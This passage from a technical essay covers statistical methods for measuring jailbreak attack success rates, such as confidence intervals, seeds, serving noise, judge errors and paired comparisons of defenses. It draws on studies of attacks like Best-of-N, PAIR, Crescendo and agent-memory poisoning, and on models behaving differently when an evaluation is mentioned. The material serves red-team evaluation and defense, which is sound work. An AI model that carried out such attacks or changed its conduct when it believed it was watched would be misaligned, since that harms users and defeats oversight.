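Drawing K − 1 responses for each prompt instead of K corrects the variance on average. But at K = 2, an unstable prompt has at most a 50% chance of showing any variation, so the estimate is rough unless the test set contains many such prompts. This method also assumes that the noise affects each prompt independently. If something shifts a whole run at once, the bootstrap has to resample complete runs, and three or four runs are too few for a reliable interval.

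### No successes, or very few

If a defense blocks all 100 attack prompts, every resample contains 100 failed attacks, and the bootstrap returns an interval of 0% to 0%, even though a defense with a true ASR of 1% would block all 100 prompts in 37% of tests. The usual formula gives the same interval because the estimated standard error is zero. BCa doesn't help, since its acceleration becomes zero divided by zero.

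Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, discuss two older intervals that handle this case. The Wilson interval contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the data. Solving for the limits gives

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed ASR and z is 1.96. With no successes the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), or 3.7% for 100 prompts.

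The Clopper–Pearson interval comes directly from the binomial distribution and contains every rate that a two-sided test at the 5% level would not reject. With no successes, the upper limit is the rate at which 100 failures in a row would have a probability of 2.5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.025, so p = 3.6%

Likewise, if an attack succeeds in all 100 attempts, the lower limit is 96.4%. The table compares the methods for 100 unrelated prompts with one response each.

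| Successes | Usual formula | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0% to 5% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 24 | 15.6% to 32.4% | 16% to 33% | 16.7% to 33.2% | 16.0% to 33.6% |

The choice of interval method makes little difference at 24 successes, but at 2 successes the usual formula gives a negative lower limit. With so few successes, the upper limits from that formula and the percentile bootstrap are also well below those from Wilson and Clopper–Pearson.

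Coverage, the share of repeated tests in which an interval contains the true rate, shows which intervals to trust. If the true ASR is 1%, nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula or the percentile bootstrap contain it in only 63% of 100-prompt tests. Nearly all the misses come from tests with no successes. Wilson intervals contain the true rate in 92% of tests and Clopper–Pearson intervals in 98%. Clopper–Pearson intervals guarantee at least 95% coverage at any true rate, but they are usually wider than necessary. Wilson intervals are designed to average about 95% coverage and can fall slightly short at particular rates.

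Both methods require the right n. If a tester sends each of 100 prompts five times and sees no successes, the upper limit on the success rate for the wider population of prompts is still 3.6%, because n is the number of prompts, 100. Using n = 500 would lower the limit to 0.7%, but that figure is valid only for the average rate on these exact prompts, and only if the five responses to each prompt vary independently. On a deterministic server, the repeated responses are identical and add no information.

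The interval is harder to compute when prompts are related. If 10 requests with 10 versions each produce no successes, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 3.6% when the versions' outcomes are independent and 31% when all versions of a request always succeed or fail together. With no successes, the tester can't estimate the correlation between versions from this test. They have to use a correlation from another test, such as one that sends the same prompts to a weaker defense, or publish the 31% limit.

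### Too few groups

A cluster bootstrap gives too narrow an interval when there are few clusters, even if each contains many prompts. Suppose a tester clusters prompts by request and has 10 requests, whose average success rates are roughly normally distributed. The percentile interval extends about 1.86 estimated standard errors to each side, but 95% coverage requires 2.26, the value from Student's t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error. The bootstrap interval is therefore 18% too narrow and covers the true rate only about 90% of the time.

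Success rates for harmful requests are often far from normally distributed, and a single request can account for most of the successes. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines whether mentioning a safety evaluation in the prompt changes how models behave. Each of its 20 items had two wordings and three framings, and each model responded seven times to every version, for 840 responses per model. The judge labeled 48 of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's responses (5.7%) as harmful compliance, and 29 of those 48 came from a single item.

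If all 840 responses were independent, the 5.7% would have a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. Treating the item as the unit raises the standard error to at least 3.4 points. In a cluster bootstrap of these data, 36% of resamples would leave out the dominant item and others would include it two or three times, so the resampled rate would depend mainly on how often that item was drawn.

Burnat and Davidson used a cluster bootstrap to check a regression rather than a plain rate. The regression tested whether an evaluation framing affected OLMo's instruction-trained version differently from its base model. They drew 1,000 resamples of 20 items, keeping all of each item's responses from both models, and refitted the regression on each resample. The table shows p-values, the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no true effect.

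| Outcome | Standard method | Cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal (common) | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Harmful compliance (rare) | 0.025 | 0.18 |

For refusals, the two methods nearly agree. For harmful compliance, 26 of the 1,000 fits failed, and Burnat and Davidson attribute the high p-value to a few other resamples with so little harmful compliance that the estimated standard error became unstable. The effect kept its direction in 99.5% of resamples, and they treat 0.025 as the main result. That seems too generous, because the standard method also assumes many groups, and the paper describes 20 as the lower limit of what it can handle. The data support the direction of the effect better than its significance. A plain ASR needs no regression, so its bootstrap always produces a number, but the interval can still be poor when one item dominates.

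With so few requests, a tester can average the results for each request and compute a t interval from those averages, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of requests minus one. This interval is a better approximation than the percentile bootstrap when the averages are roughly normally distributed, but it is also unreliable when one request dominates the results. Only collecting more requests fully solves the problem.

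### Whether to use the bootstrap at all

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, because such an average is approximately normal by the central limit theorem (CLT) and its standard error has a one-line formula. Miller would reserve the bootstrap for complicated sampling schemes or statistics. For defense A, the bootstrap gave the same standard error as the formula.

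Bowyer and colleagues object to using the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less often than their nominal level, even with 10,000 resamples each. Wilson intervals came close to their nominal coverage at every test size.

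They also recommend a Bayesian interval. It starts from the assumption that all true rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely and updates it with the results. For s successes and f failures, the updated distribution is

Beta(1 + s, 1 + f)

and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. After 100 failures it extends from just above zero to 3.6%. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the starting assumption.

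The simulation favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Against a strong defense, true jailbreak success rates are more likely to be near zero. Bowyer and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch separately and found that the Bayesian intervals generally covered the true rate at least as often as intervals from the usual formula. The Wilson interval performs well without a starting assumption about the true rate, so it is easier to defend in a published comparison.

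The paper disagrees with Miller less than its title suggests. Both accept the usual formula for thousands of independent questions, and neither recommends the bootstrap for a plain percentage. The 92.5% coverage is an average over all true rates, and the shortfall is concentrated near 0% and 100%. With 100 prompts, the usual formula's interval contains a true rate of 50% about 94% of the time, but a true rate of 1% only 63% of the time. The formula is therefore adequate for an ASR of 40% on 150 prompts, but not for an ASR of 1%. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute and works in both cases, so there is little reason to use the usual formula for single responses to unrelated prompts.

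With related prompts the choice is less clear. Miller uses clustered standard errors, which again rely on a normal approximation. In a second simulation, Bowyer and colleagues gave each group of questions its own success rate and found that only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at all sample sizes. The model has two unknowns, the overall success rate θ and a number d that is larger when groups are more alike:

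success rate of a group ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

Two results from the same group then have a correlation of 1/(d + 1), so d = 1 gives the correlation of 0.5 used above. The computer draws many candidate pairs of θ and d, weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of successes in every group, and reads the interval from the weighted values of θ. The simulated data again came from the model that the method assumes, but the method is still a useful check on a cluster bootstrap for a test with 10 or 20 requests.

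### Intervals in published attack tests

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of attack on the long-term memory of language-model agents. The bootstrap is worth using for its ASR because the denominator changes from sample to sample. The ASR counts only queries that a model handles correctly both without any memory and with a clean one, so the number of eligible queries depends on the model's own behavior. Pan, Shao and colleagues drew 10,000 resamples and recalculated the ASR over the eligible queries each time. They resampled whole test cases because one case can produce several queries.

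A bootstrap interval can be almost the same as one from the simple formula. For one kind of attack on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the multiple-choice test, Pan and colleagues report an ASR of 66.2%, with an interval of 59.9% to 72.3%. The simple formula with about 219 eligible queries gives 59.9% to 72.5%. The interval does not account for the queries that the ASR leaves out. In the free-form test, the same model had an average ASR of 65.0%, with an interval of 61.0% to 68.9%, but confirmed successes made up only 37.2% of all queries.

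Resampling individual cases may give too narrow an interval for the average over the five kinds of attack. The 1,016 cases came from 235 scenarios, so most scenarios must have supplied several cases. DeepSeek's multiple-choice average of 58.8% has an interval of 55.9% to 61.8%, about as wide as it would be if the five results were unrelated. If results from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.2 across attacks, the interval should be about a third wider. Resampling scenarios with all their cases would show whether the interval is too narrow. Burnat and Davidson's bootstrap does this kind of resampling, keeping both wordings and all three framings of each item together.

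*AttackEval* (Jackson Wang, 2026) used only 200 bootstrap resamples for each combination of attack category and defense, with 25 prompts per category. Its ASR is the share of prompts that pass a filter. Against the strongest filter, the highest ASR for a single category was 76% (19 of 25). A bootstrap with unlimited resamples would give an interval of 60% to 92% for that result. With 200 resamples, random variation in the resampling would put the lower limit at 56% more than a quarter of the time, compared with about 3% of the time with 10,000 resamples. The Wilson interval, 57% to 89%, requires no random numbers.

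Without a defense, every category in *AttackEval* has an ASR of 100%, so a bootstrap interval would have zero width. That is correct here because every prompt passes by definition when there is no filter. If 25 of 25 prompts had got harmful answers from a real model, the Clopper–Pearson interval would start at 86%. The paper's highest figure for a pair of categories, 97.6%, comes from a formula that combines the two separate rates and adds an assumed bonus, and resampling prompts can't measure the uncertainty in that assumption.

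Other tests use the older Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals. Kadadekar's batching study gave an interval of 75% to 97% for 28 unsafe flips out of 31, which matches Wilson's formula. Beyer and colleagues gave an interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for 75 successes in 150, which matches Clopper–Pearson. Both methods are suitable for single labels on unrelated prompts, though the 31 flips may not meet that condition.

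### Choosing an interval

The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals require a yes-or-no label for each prompt, but averaging several responses per prompt gives fractions. Putting the average ASR and the number of prompts into Wilson's formula gives a slightly wide interval, because averages vary less than single labels. For defense A with five responses per prompt, the formula uses a variance of 0.182, while the true value is 0.174. The extra width is acceptable when the ASR is near zero, where the bootstrap is least reliable. If a prompt counts as a success when any of its K responses succeeds, it has a single label and Wilson's formula applies directly.

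| What the tester has | Suitable interval |
|---|---|
| One label per prompt, unrelated prompts | Wilson, or Clopper–Pearson if the coverage must never fall below 95% |
| No successes, or only successes | Wilson or Clopper–Pearson, with n equal to the number of unrelated prompts |
| Several responses per prompt, for the wider population | Bootstrap of the prompt averages, or their ordinary standard error if there are many |
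| Several responses per prompt, for these exact prompts | Bootstrap of the responses within each prompt, drawing K − 1 of them |
| Many requests, each in several versions | Cluster bootstrap of whole requests |
| Only 10 or 20 requests, each in several versions | t interval on the request averages, checked against a Bayesian model of the groups |
| A ratio whose denominator also varies | Bootstrap of the largest unit that the tester would draw afresh |

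Readers can judge a bootstrap interval only if the tester states which units were resampled, how many of those units the test contained, and how many resamples were drawn. "95% bootstrap interval, 10,000 resamples" omits the unit, which matters most because resampling 100 prompts and resampling the 10 requests they are based on can give standard errors that differ by more than a factor of two.

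## What repeated runs and seeds measure

Repeating a test measures only the variation from sources that can change between runs. If a tester resends saved attack prompts at temperature zero, changing the sampling seed has no effect, because greedy decoding makes no random draws. Any difference in the results comes from another source, such as the server or the judge.

### What each kind of repeat draws afresh

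| What the tester changes | What can vary as a result |
|---|---|
| Sampling seed, at temperature zero | Nothing |
| Sampling seed, at a higher temperature | The responses |
| Server load and the order of requests | The rounding, and sometimes the responses |
| The attack's search seed | The attack prompts, and with them the responses |
| The judge's seed, if the judge samples its verdicts | The labels on borderline responses |

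Two papers can both report "three seeds at temperature zero" and mean different things. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran an automated security scanner three times on each of three models, with the models' temperature at zero. They expected any variation between runs to come mainly from the commercial services hosting the models. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) also used three seeds and temperature zero, but the seed controlled the search for attacks, so each run produced its own attack prompts. That design should produce a much larger spread between runs.

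A fixed search seed does not guarantee the same prompts either. Mitra's search sent five requests at a time to models on a vLLM server. Unless the server is batch-invariant, rounding can change a response and its score, and therefore which attack the search keeps and builds on. Running the search again with the same seed would show how much of the spread comes from the server.

### Repeats that can catch serving noise

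Back-to-back runs may not reveal serving noise. If the same script sends the same 100 prompts in the same order to an otherwise idle server, the server will form much the same batches each time. Suppose the four unstable prompts of defense A succeed in large batches and fail in small ones. Five runs in a row on a busy server would all give 26%, and five on a quiet one would all give 22%. Either way, the tester would see no label flips and might conclude that the system is deterministic.

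Xin and colleagues avoided this in their test on math problems by changing how many requests they sent at once. A jailbreak tester with a private server could use six runs:

| Runs | Requests sent at once | Order of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | The same in both |
| 3 and 4 | 8 | Original, then shuffled |
| 5 and 6 | 64, mixed with unrelated requests | Original, then shuffled |

The tester should clear the server's prefix cache before each run and save every response. Runs 1 and 2 are a control. If their responses differ, something other than batching is the cause, such as a change in hardware or software. If they match but the other runs differ from them, the likely cause is the load or the order. The average over all six runs estimates the ASR for this mixture of loads, which may differ from the mixture real users create.

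If the judge is a language model on a shared server, serving noise can also change its labels. The simplest fix is to label each distinct text once and reuse that label wherever the text recurs. A label then flips between runs only when the response changes, although the judge can still mislabel a reworded refusal.

Someone testing a commercial service can't set the server load, but can shuffle the prompts and spread the runs over different hours and days. Three runs within ten minutes may all sample the same load. Longer gaps between runs bring in other changes, such as model updates, so the tester should record the model version and time of each run.

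### Mean, any and all

A tester with k attempts per prompt can compute an ASR from them in three common ways. If prompt i succeeds in a share p_i of attempts and the attempts are independent, the expected results are as follows.

| Summary | Expected value, averaged over prompts | Defense A, k = 5 | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | p_i | 24% | How often a single attempt succeeds |
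| Any success | 1 − (1 − p_i)^k | 25.9% | How many prompts work for an attacker who can try k times |
| All successes | p_i^k | 22.1% | How many prompts work k times in a row |

Under defense A, 22 prompts always succeed. Four others are unstable, each with a 31/32 chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 1/32 chance of succeeding every time. The "any" rate is therefore (22 + 4 × 31/32)/100, and the "all" rate is (22 + 4 × 1/32)/100.

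The three figures are close because most prompts in defense A have the same outcome on every attempt. If the success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, the mean would be 50%, the "any" rate 83%, and the "all" rate 17%. As k grows, the mean stays the same, the "any" rate rises, and the "all" rate falls. With two attempts, the gap between "any" and "all" is the average of 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is the flip rate between two runs.

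Each summary answers a different question, so none is a correction of another. A developer who wants to know whether a patch blocks a known jailbreak every time needs the "any" rate. The "all" rate suits a study of prompts that an attacker could share with others and expect to work. The mean is the right measure of harm from a prompt that many users each try once.

A reader also can't convert one of these rates into another from the published percentage alone. Putting defense A's mean of 24% into the formula for at least one success in five runs gives 1 − 0.76^5, or 75%, but the actual rate is 25.9%. The formula has to be applied to each prompt before averaging, which requires the results for individual prompts.

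### Whether a single attempt inflates the rate

Monteuuis and colleagues use the "all" rule to argue that published ASRs are systematically inflated. Of the four attacks they ran, Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt, PAIR and TAP have a second language model rewrite it, and Crescendo uses a conversation of several turns. They targeted five models from Meta, Google and IBM, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and used two sizes of Meta's Llama Guard 3 as judges. They ran each attack with five search seeds and compared 11 combinations of attack, model and judge.

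| Change | Effect on the ASR |
|---|---|
| Ten harmful verdicts out of ten, instead of one out of one | Falls by 12 to 24 points |
| Judge's temperature raised from 0 to 1.0 | Falls by 15 to 54 points |
| Target's temperature raised from 0 to 1.0 | Moves by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction |
| Another search seed | Moves by up to 20 points in most cases, 50 in the worst |
| Search accepts a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts, instead of one | All-of-ten rate rises by 12 to 30 points |

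The ten verdicts were most likely ten readings of the same response. With the judge's temperature at zero, the ASR for ten verdicts was exactly the same as for one, even though the target model's temperature was above zero in the standard setting. If the model had written a new response for each verdict, some labels would probably have changed. The fall of 12 to 24 points therefore most likely measures the judge's randomness rather than how often the jailbreaks would work again. The paper's introduction suggests otherwise, because it describes prompts that fail when someone tries them again.

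A single attempt per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the mean, which is the quantity most readers would expect. The fall therefore also doesn't show that the single-verdict rate is too high. The "all" rate is lower than the mean whenever any prompt is unstable, because p^k is less than p when p is strictly between 0 and 1. The same reasoning applied to the "any" rule would imply that single attempts understate the ASR.

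The paper is inconsistent about the effect of the judge's temperature. Its list of contributions states that raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 inflates the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 points, but its results section describes a 54-point fall in the all-of-ten rate, from 86% to 32% for Crescendo. The arithmetic supports a fall. A response that the judge always labels harmful at temperature zero might get that label 90% of the time at 1.0, which gives it a 35% chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row. A response labeled safe at temperature zero has less than a 50% chance of a harmful verdict at 1.0, so it has less than a 0.1% chance of ten. Raising the temperature can therefore hardly increase the all-of-ten rate, though it can move the single-verdict rate either way. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes the problem with fewer judge calls than collecting ten verdicts.

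A search that stops at its first success can inflate the ASR, because some of the prompts it saves succeeded only by chance. Suppose the candidate prompts have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, a prompt saved after one success will work again two thirds of the time, and one saved after ten successes in a row will work again 92% of the time. Sending each saved prompt once more and counting only the new result removes this bias. Requiring ten harmful verdicts during the search, as Monteuuis and colleagues propose, produces more reliable prompts, but it also lets the search run longer, so it changes the attack as well as the measurement.

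The reliability of these figures depends on whether the test had 10 prompts or 1,000. Nearly all the percentages in the text are multiples of 2, as they would be with 10 prompts and five seeds, and the prompts come from JailbreakBench's set of only 100 requests. With 1,000 prompts and five seeds, a Wilson interval around an ASR of 50% is ±1.4 points. With 10 prompts, it is ±13 points if based on all 50 results and ±26 if based on the 10 separate requests. If the test had only 10 prompts, the unchanged ranking of attacks gives little support to the paper's advice that testers needn't report the attack seed when comparing attacks.

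### Success within many attempts

The "any" rate describes an attacker who keeps retrying, but measuring it directly for a thousand attempts per request takes a lot of compute. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SABER, a method that predicts the rate from fewer attempts. Each attempt draws a new attack prompt, a new response and a new verdict, so the repeats cover the whole attack. ASR@N is the paper's notation for the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts.

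Putting each request's observed success rate over 100 attempts into 1 − (1 − p)^N fails to predict ASR@1000 when successes are rare. A request with a true success probability of 0.2% has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts. The formula then gives a 0% chance of success in 1,000 attempts, but the true chance of at least one success is 86%.

SABER instead assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The tester counts the successes for each request, finds the α and β that make those counts most likely, and uses the approximation

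ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so a larger α means that the risk grows faster with more attempts. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.) With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, a single attempt succeeds 9% of the time. The "any" rate is about 74% after 100 attempts and 89% after 1,000.

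The tests of SABER used three attacks, two models and two judges on 159 HarmBench requests. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The best attack also depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to a prompt's letters worked less often on the first attempt than suffixes from a trained generator, but had overtaken them by the 15th.

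Repeating the prediction shows how much it varies but does not reveal errors in its assumptions. For the random letter changes against GPT-4.1-mini, five independent predictions averaged 89.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, while the measured ASR@1000 was 92.6%. The assumed Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. This could mislead for a defense like A, in which 74 prompts never succeed. The paper's confidence interval for its main version of the method also omits some uncertainty because it treats the ASR measured after the first n attempts as exact. With 159 requests and an ASR of 60%, that figure has a standard error of 3.9 points as an estimate for the wider population of requests.

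Nguyen and colleagues measured an "any" rate without an attack by sending 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, no request succeeded under any of the three judges. With all 100 responses, the ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by a language-model judge. It was about 42% by an informal manual review. The keyword result means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase, and some of those responses were incoherent.

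If all 50 requests were equally vulnerable, a success probability of 0.7% per attempt would be enough to produce the 50% result. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless responses would produce the same result with no real successes. The manual review makes that extreme case unlikely here, but the "any" rule still magnifies a judge's errors. In an illustration from the same paper, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate labels 39.5% of requests successful after 50 harmless responses to each.

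Limiting the number of attempts can change which attack looks better. On the Vicuna model, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% and DeepInception, which wraps it in layers of fiction, scored 32%. When the researchers limited both attacks to five responses per request, rewriting scored 16% and DeepInception 66%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the response limit can't explain the whole reversal. The paper points out that 100 responses per request still make up a single experiment. They give one "any" rate, but measuring how much that rate varies requires new experiments.

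### Variation that a whole run shares

Some random events affect all the results in a run. If an attack's search finds a productive idea early, many of its later prompts build on it, and the whole run scores high. Resampling the prompts from that run can't reveal the effect of this early luck, because they all benefited from it.

Mitra, for example, tested four generations of Google's Gemma models with an evolutionary search that keeps the best attack it finds for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm, up to 288 in all. The ASR is the share of saved attacks that a judge labels both harmful and not refused. For Gemma 2, the ASR ranged from 9.7% to 30.6% across three seeds. The paper reports a mean of 19.0% ± 10.6, so the remaining seed must have given about 16.7%.

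If a tester had only one run with an ASR of 19% and resampled its 288 attacks, the standard error would be about 2.3 points. The actual standard deviation between runs was more than four times as large. When a run shifts all its results by a shared amount with standard deviation τ, and separate results within the run have variance w, the standard deviation of a one-run ASR is

√(τ² + w/n)

A larger n reduces only the second term. Ten times as many saved attacks per run would cut that term from 2.3 points to 0.7, but the total would fall only from 10.6 to 10.4. Reducing the total much further requires running the search more times.

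The symbol ± is ambiguous in such results. Mitra's 10.6 points are a standard deviation, which describes how far single runs typically fall from the average. The standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the three-run average, is 10.6/√3, or 6.1 points. With only three runs, a 95% t interval extends 4.30 standard errors to each side instead of the 1.96 used for large samples, so it is 19.0% ± 26 points. This interval is so wide that its lower limit is below zero, so three runs establish little about the average.

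| Number of seeds | Standard error, if the standard deviation is 10.6 | 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 points | ± 26 points |
| 5 | 4.7 | ± 13 |
| 10 | 3.4 | ± 7.6 |
| 20 | 2.4 | ± 5.0 |

Going from three seeds to five halves the width of the interval, and each seed added after that narrows it much less. The t interval assumes that results from different seeds are roughly normally distributed, which a few seeds can't confirm. Sometimes the results plainly contradict it, as with copyright requests to Gemma 4, where the three seeds gave 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%. The paper's table reports 25.0% ± 38.5 for this category, but the three values, given in a note, are far more informative. With five seeds or fewer, a tester can print every result.

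Small numbers of seeds also limit significance tests. All three seeds for Gemma 3 scored between 32.9% and 35.2%, above every seed for Gemma 2. A permutation test calculates how often such a separation would arise if the model made no difference. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them separate the groups completely, one in each direction. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, however far apart the models are. With four seeds per model it would be 2/70, or 0.03. An earlier version of the paper reported p-values of 0.030 and 0.032 from three seeds, which Mitra withdrew after finding that the software had left out some of the possible divisions.

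Serving can also shift the ASR of a whole run, for instance if a provider updates its model or routes one day's requests to different hardware. Testers can look for this by comparing the spread of ASRs across complete runs with the spread expected if labels flipped independently on each prompt. For defense A, independent flips would produce a spread of 1 point, which is consistent with runs of 24%, 25% and 23% but not with runs of 24%, 31% and 19%.

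### Judge errors that every repeat makes again

Judging the same response again reveals a judge's error only if the judge gives a different label. Most of the default judges in Garak, a widely used open-source scanner, are fixed rules, such as searches for particular phrases, so they give the same label every time. Erez and colleagues compared Garak's default judges with a language-model judge on the same responses. The two kinds of judge disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six. The researchers then had another language model check the labels in those 22 categories. It agreed with Garak's judges on 72% of responses and with the language-model judge on 89%.

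In the "Misleading" category, Garak's judge agreed with the checking model on only 2% of responses. A fixed rule gives the same text the same label every time, so a tester who looked only at agreement between runs would have considered these results very reliable. The checking model is also imperfect, as it matched 93% of 200 labels by the paper's first author.

Erez and colleagues conclude that an ASR can vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the judge. This margin is the share of responses on which the judge and the checking model disagree. It is a worst case, because an ASR shifts by the full amount only if all the errors go the same way.

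Combining several judges doesn't reliably help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which four judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. In the same study, people rated only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 flagged responses as harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts and its description of the ratings both support 22%.) An attack that tries thousands of variations until a judge flags a response will find the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

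The correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. It removes the false alarms but does not restore the successes that the judge missed. If α is the true success rate and TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, then

measured ASR × precision = TPR × α

The corrected figure is too low unless the judge catches every real success. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that different kinds of judge erred in opposite directions. A dedicated classifier flagged too many responses as successes, and the correction lowered its ASR by about 16%. Language-model judges erred mostly by missing real successes, which the correction can't fix. The paper recommends publishing both precision and TPR, measured on human-labeled responses from the same test. Precision can differ between tests even if the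 judge's error rates don't. A judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures has a precision of 95% when the true ASR is 50%, but only 27% when it is 2%.

If the tester knows both TPR and FPR, the judge's false-alarm rate, they can solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the same error rates, defense A's measured 24% becomes 22.4%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the two rates from a small set of human labels and uses them to adjust the pass mark instead of the result. For example, to show that the true ASR is below 10% with this judge, a tester would have to show that the measured ASR is below 13.5% (5% + 0.85 × 10%).

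The estimated error rates add about 2.1 percentage points of standard error to the corrected 22.4% if they come from 100 human-labeled successes and 100 human-labeled failures. Reducing that error requires more human labels for the same attack and model rather than more runs or attack prompts.

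## How uncertainty changes comparisons between defenses

Suppose a tester sends the same 100 attack prompts to a model behind defense A and then behind defense B, collecting one response per prompt under each defense. In this invented example, 24 prompts succeed against A and 17 against B, so B's ASR is 7 percentage points lower. How much of that difference could be chance depends on how many prompts succeed against both defenses, which can't be determined from the two rates alone.

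### Comparing prompt by prompt

A tester who ignores the overlap treats the two rates as if they came from unrelated sets of prompts, and adds their variances:

SE = √(0.24 × 0.76 / 100 + 0.17 × 0.83 / 100) = 5.7 points

The 95% interval for the difference is then 7 ± 11 points, which leaves room for B to be 4 points worse than A. A paired comparison uses the outcome of each prompt against both defenses:

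| | Succeeds against B | Fails against B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds against A | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Fails against A | 2 | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Only 11 prompts have different outcomes, and statisticians call these discordant. Subtracting B's label from A's gives +1 for nine prompts, −1 for two and 0 for the other 89. If ψ is the discordant share and d the average difference, the standard error is

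SE = √((ψ − d²) / n) = √((0.11 − 0.07²) / 100) = 3.2 points

and the interval shrinks to 7 ± 6.4 points, or 0.6 to 13.4.

Pairing helps because some requests get through almost any defense and others through none. A test set that happens to contain many difficult requests raises both rates, and the increase cancels in the difference. In general,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

In the example, the labels for A and B have a correlation of 0.68, and pairing removes about two thirds of the variance. Without pairing, the tester would need three times as many prompts for the same precision. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" and recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions. Pairing cancels only the variation that comes from the prompts' shared difficulty. Random variation in the responses is independent for the two defenses, so pairing does not reduce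 the serving noise in the difference.

Two systems can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap as a sign that the systems are equal. The Wilson intervals here, 16.7% to 33.2% for A and 10.9% to 25.5% for B, overlap by almost nine points, yet the paired interval for the difference excludes zero. The same can happen without pairing. If two rates have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals separate only when the rates differ by 3.9 times that standard error, but a difference of 2.8 times is already significant at the 5% level.

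### Why the interval and the exact test disagree

The usual significance test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 89 prompts that had the same outcome twice. If the defenses were equally good, each of the 11 discordant prompts would be equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test adds up the probabilities of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2:

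p = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55) / 2^11 = 0.065

This difference is not significant at the 5% level under an exact test, although the 95% interval excludes zero. The interval relies on a normal approximation, which treats the number of discordant prompts in B's favor as continuous and gives a p-value of 0.03. The exact test treats the 11 discordant prompts as coin tosses, so its possible p-values come in large steps. A 10 to 1 split gives 0.012 and a 9 to 2 split gives 0.065, with no possible value between them. If the defenses were equal, the exact test would therefore give a significant result only 1.2% of the time instead of 5%.

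The exact test's false positive rate is below its nominal 5%, and the normal interval is slightly too narrow. The mid-p value, a compromise, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.039. All three methods give the same moderate evidence that B is better. The tester should choose one method before seeing the results and publish the difference with its interval whether or not the p-value is below 5%.

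The same two percentages can come with stronger or weaker evidence, depending on the overlap:

| Succeeds against both | Only against A | Only against B | Difference | McNemar's exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 0 | 7 ± 5.0 points | 0.016 |
| 15 | 9 | 2 | 7 ± 6.4 points | 0.065 |
| 9 | 15 | 8 | 7 ± 9.3 points | 0.21 |

Readers of a paper that reports only 24% and 17% cannot tell which row applies. They can still rule out some claims of significance, because the exact test cannot reach the 5% level with fewer than six discordant prompts. With five, the p-value is at least 0.0625, even if all five favor the same defense.

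### Three changed labels

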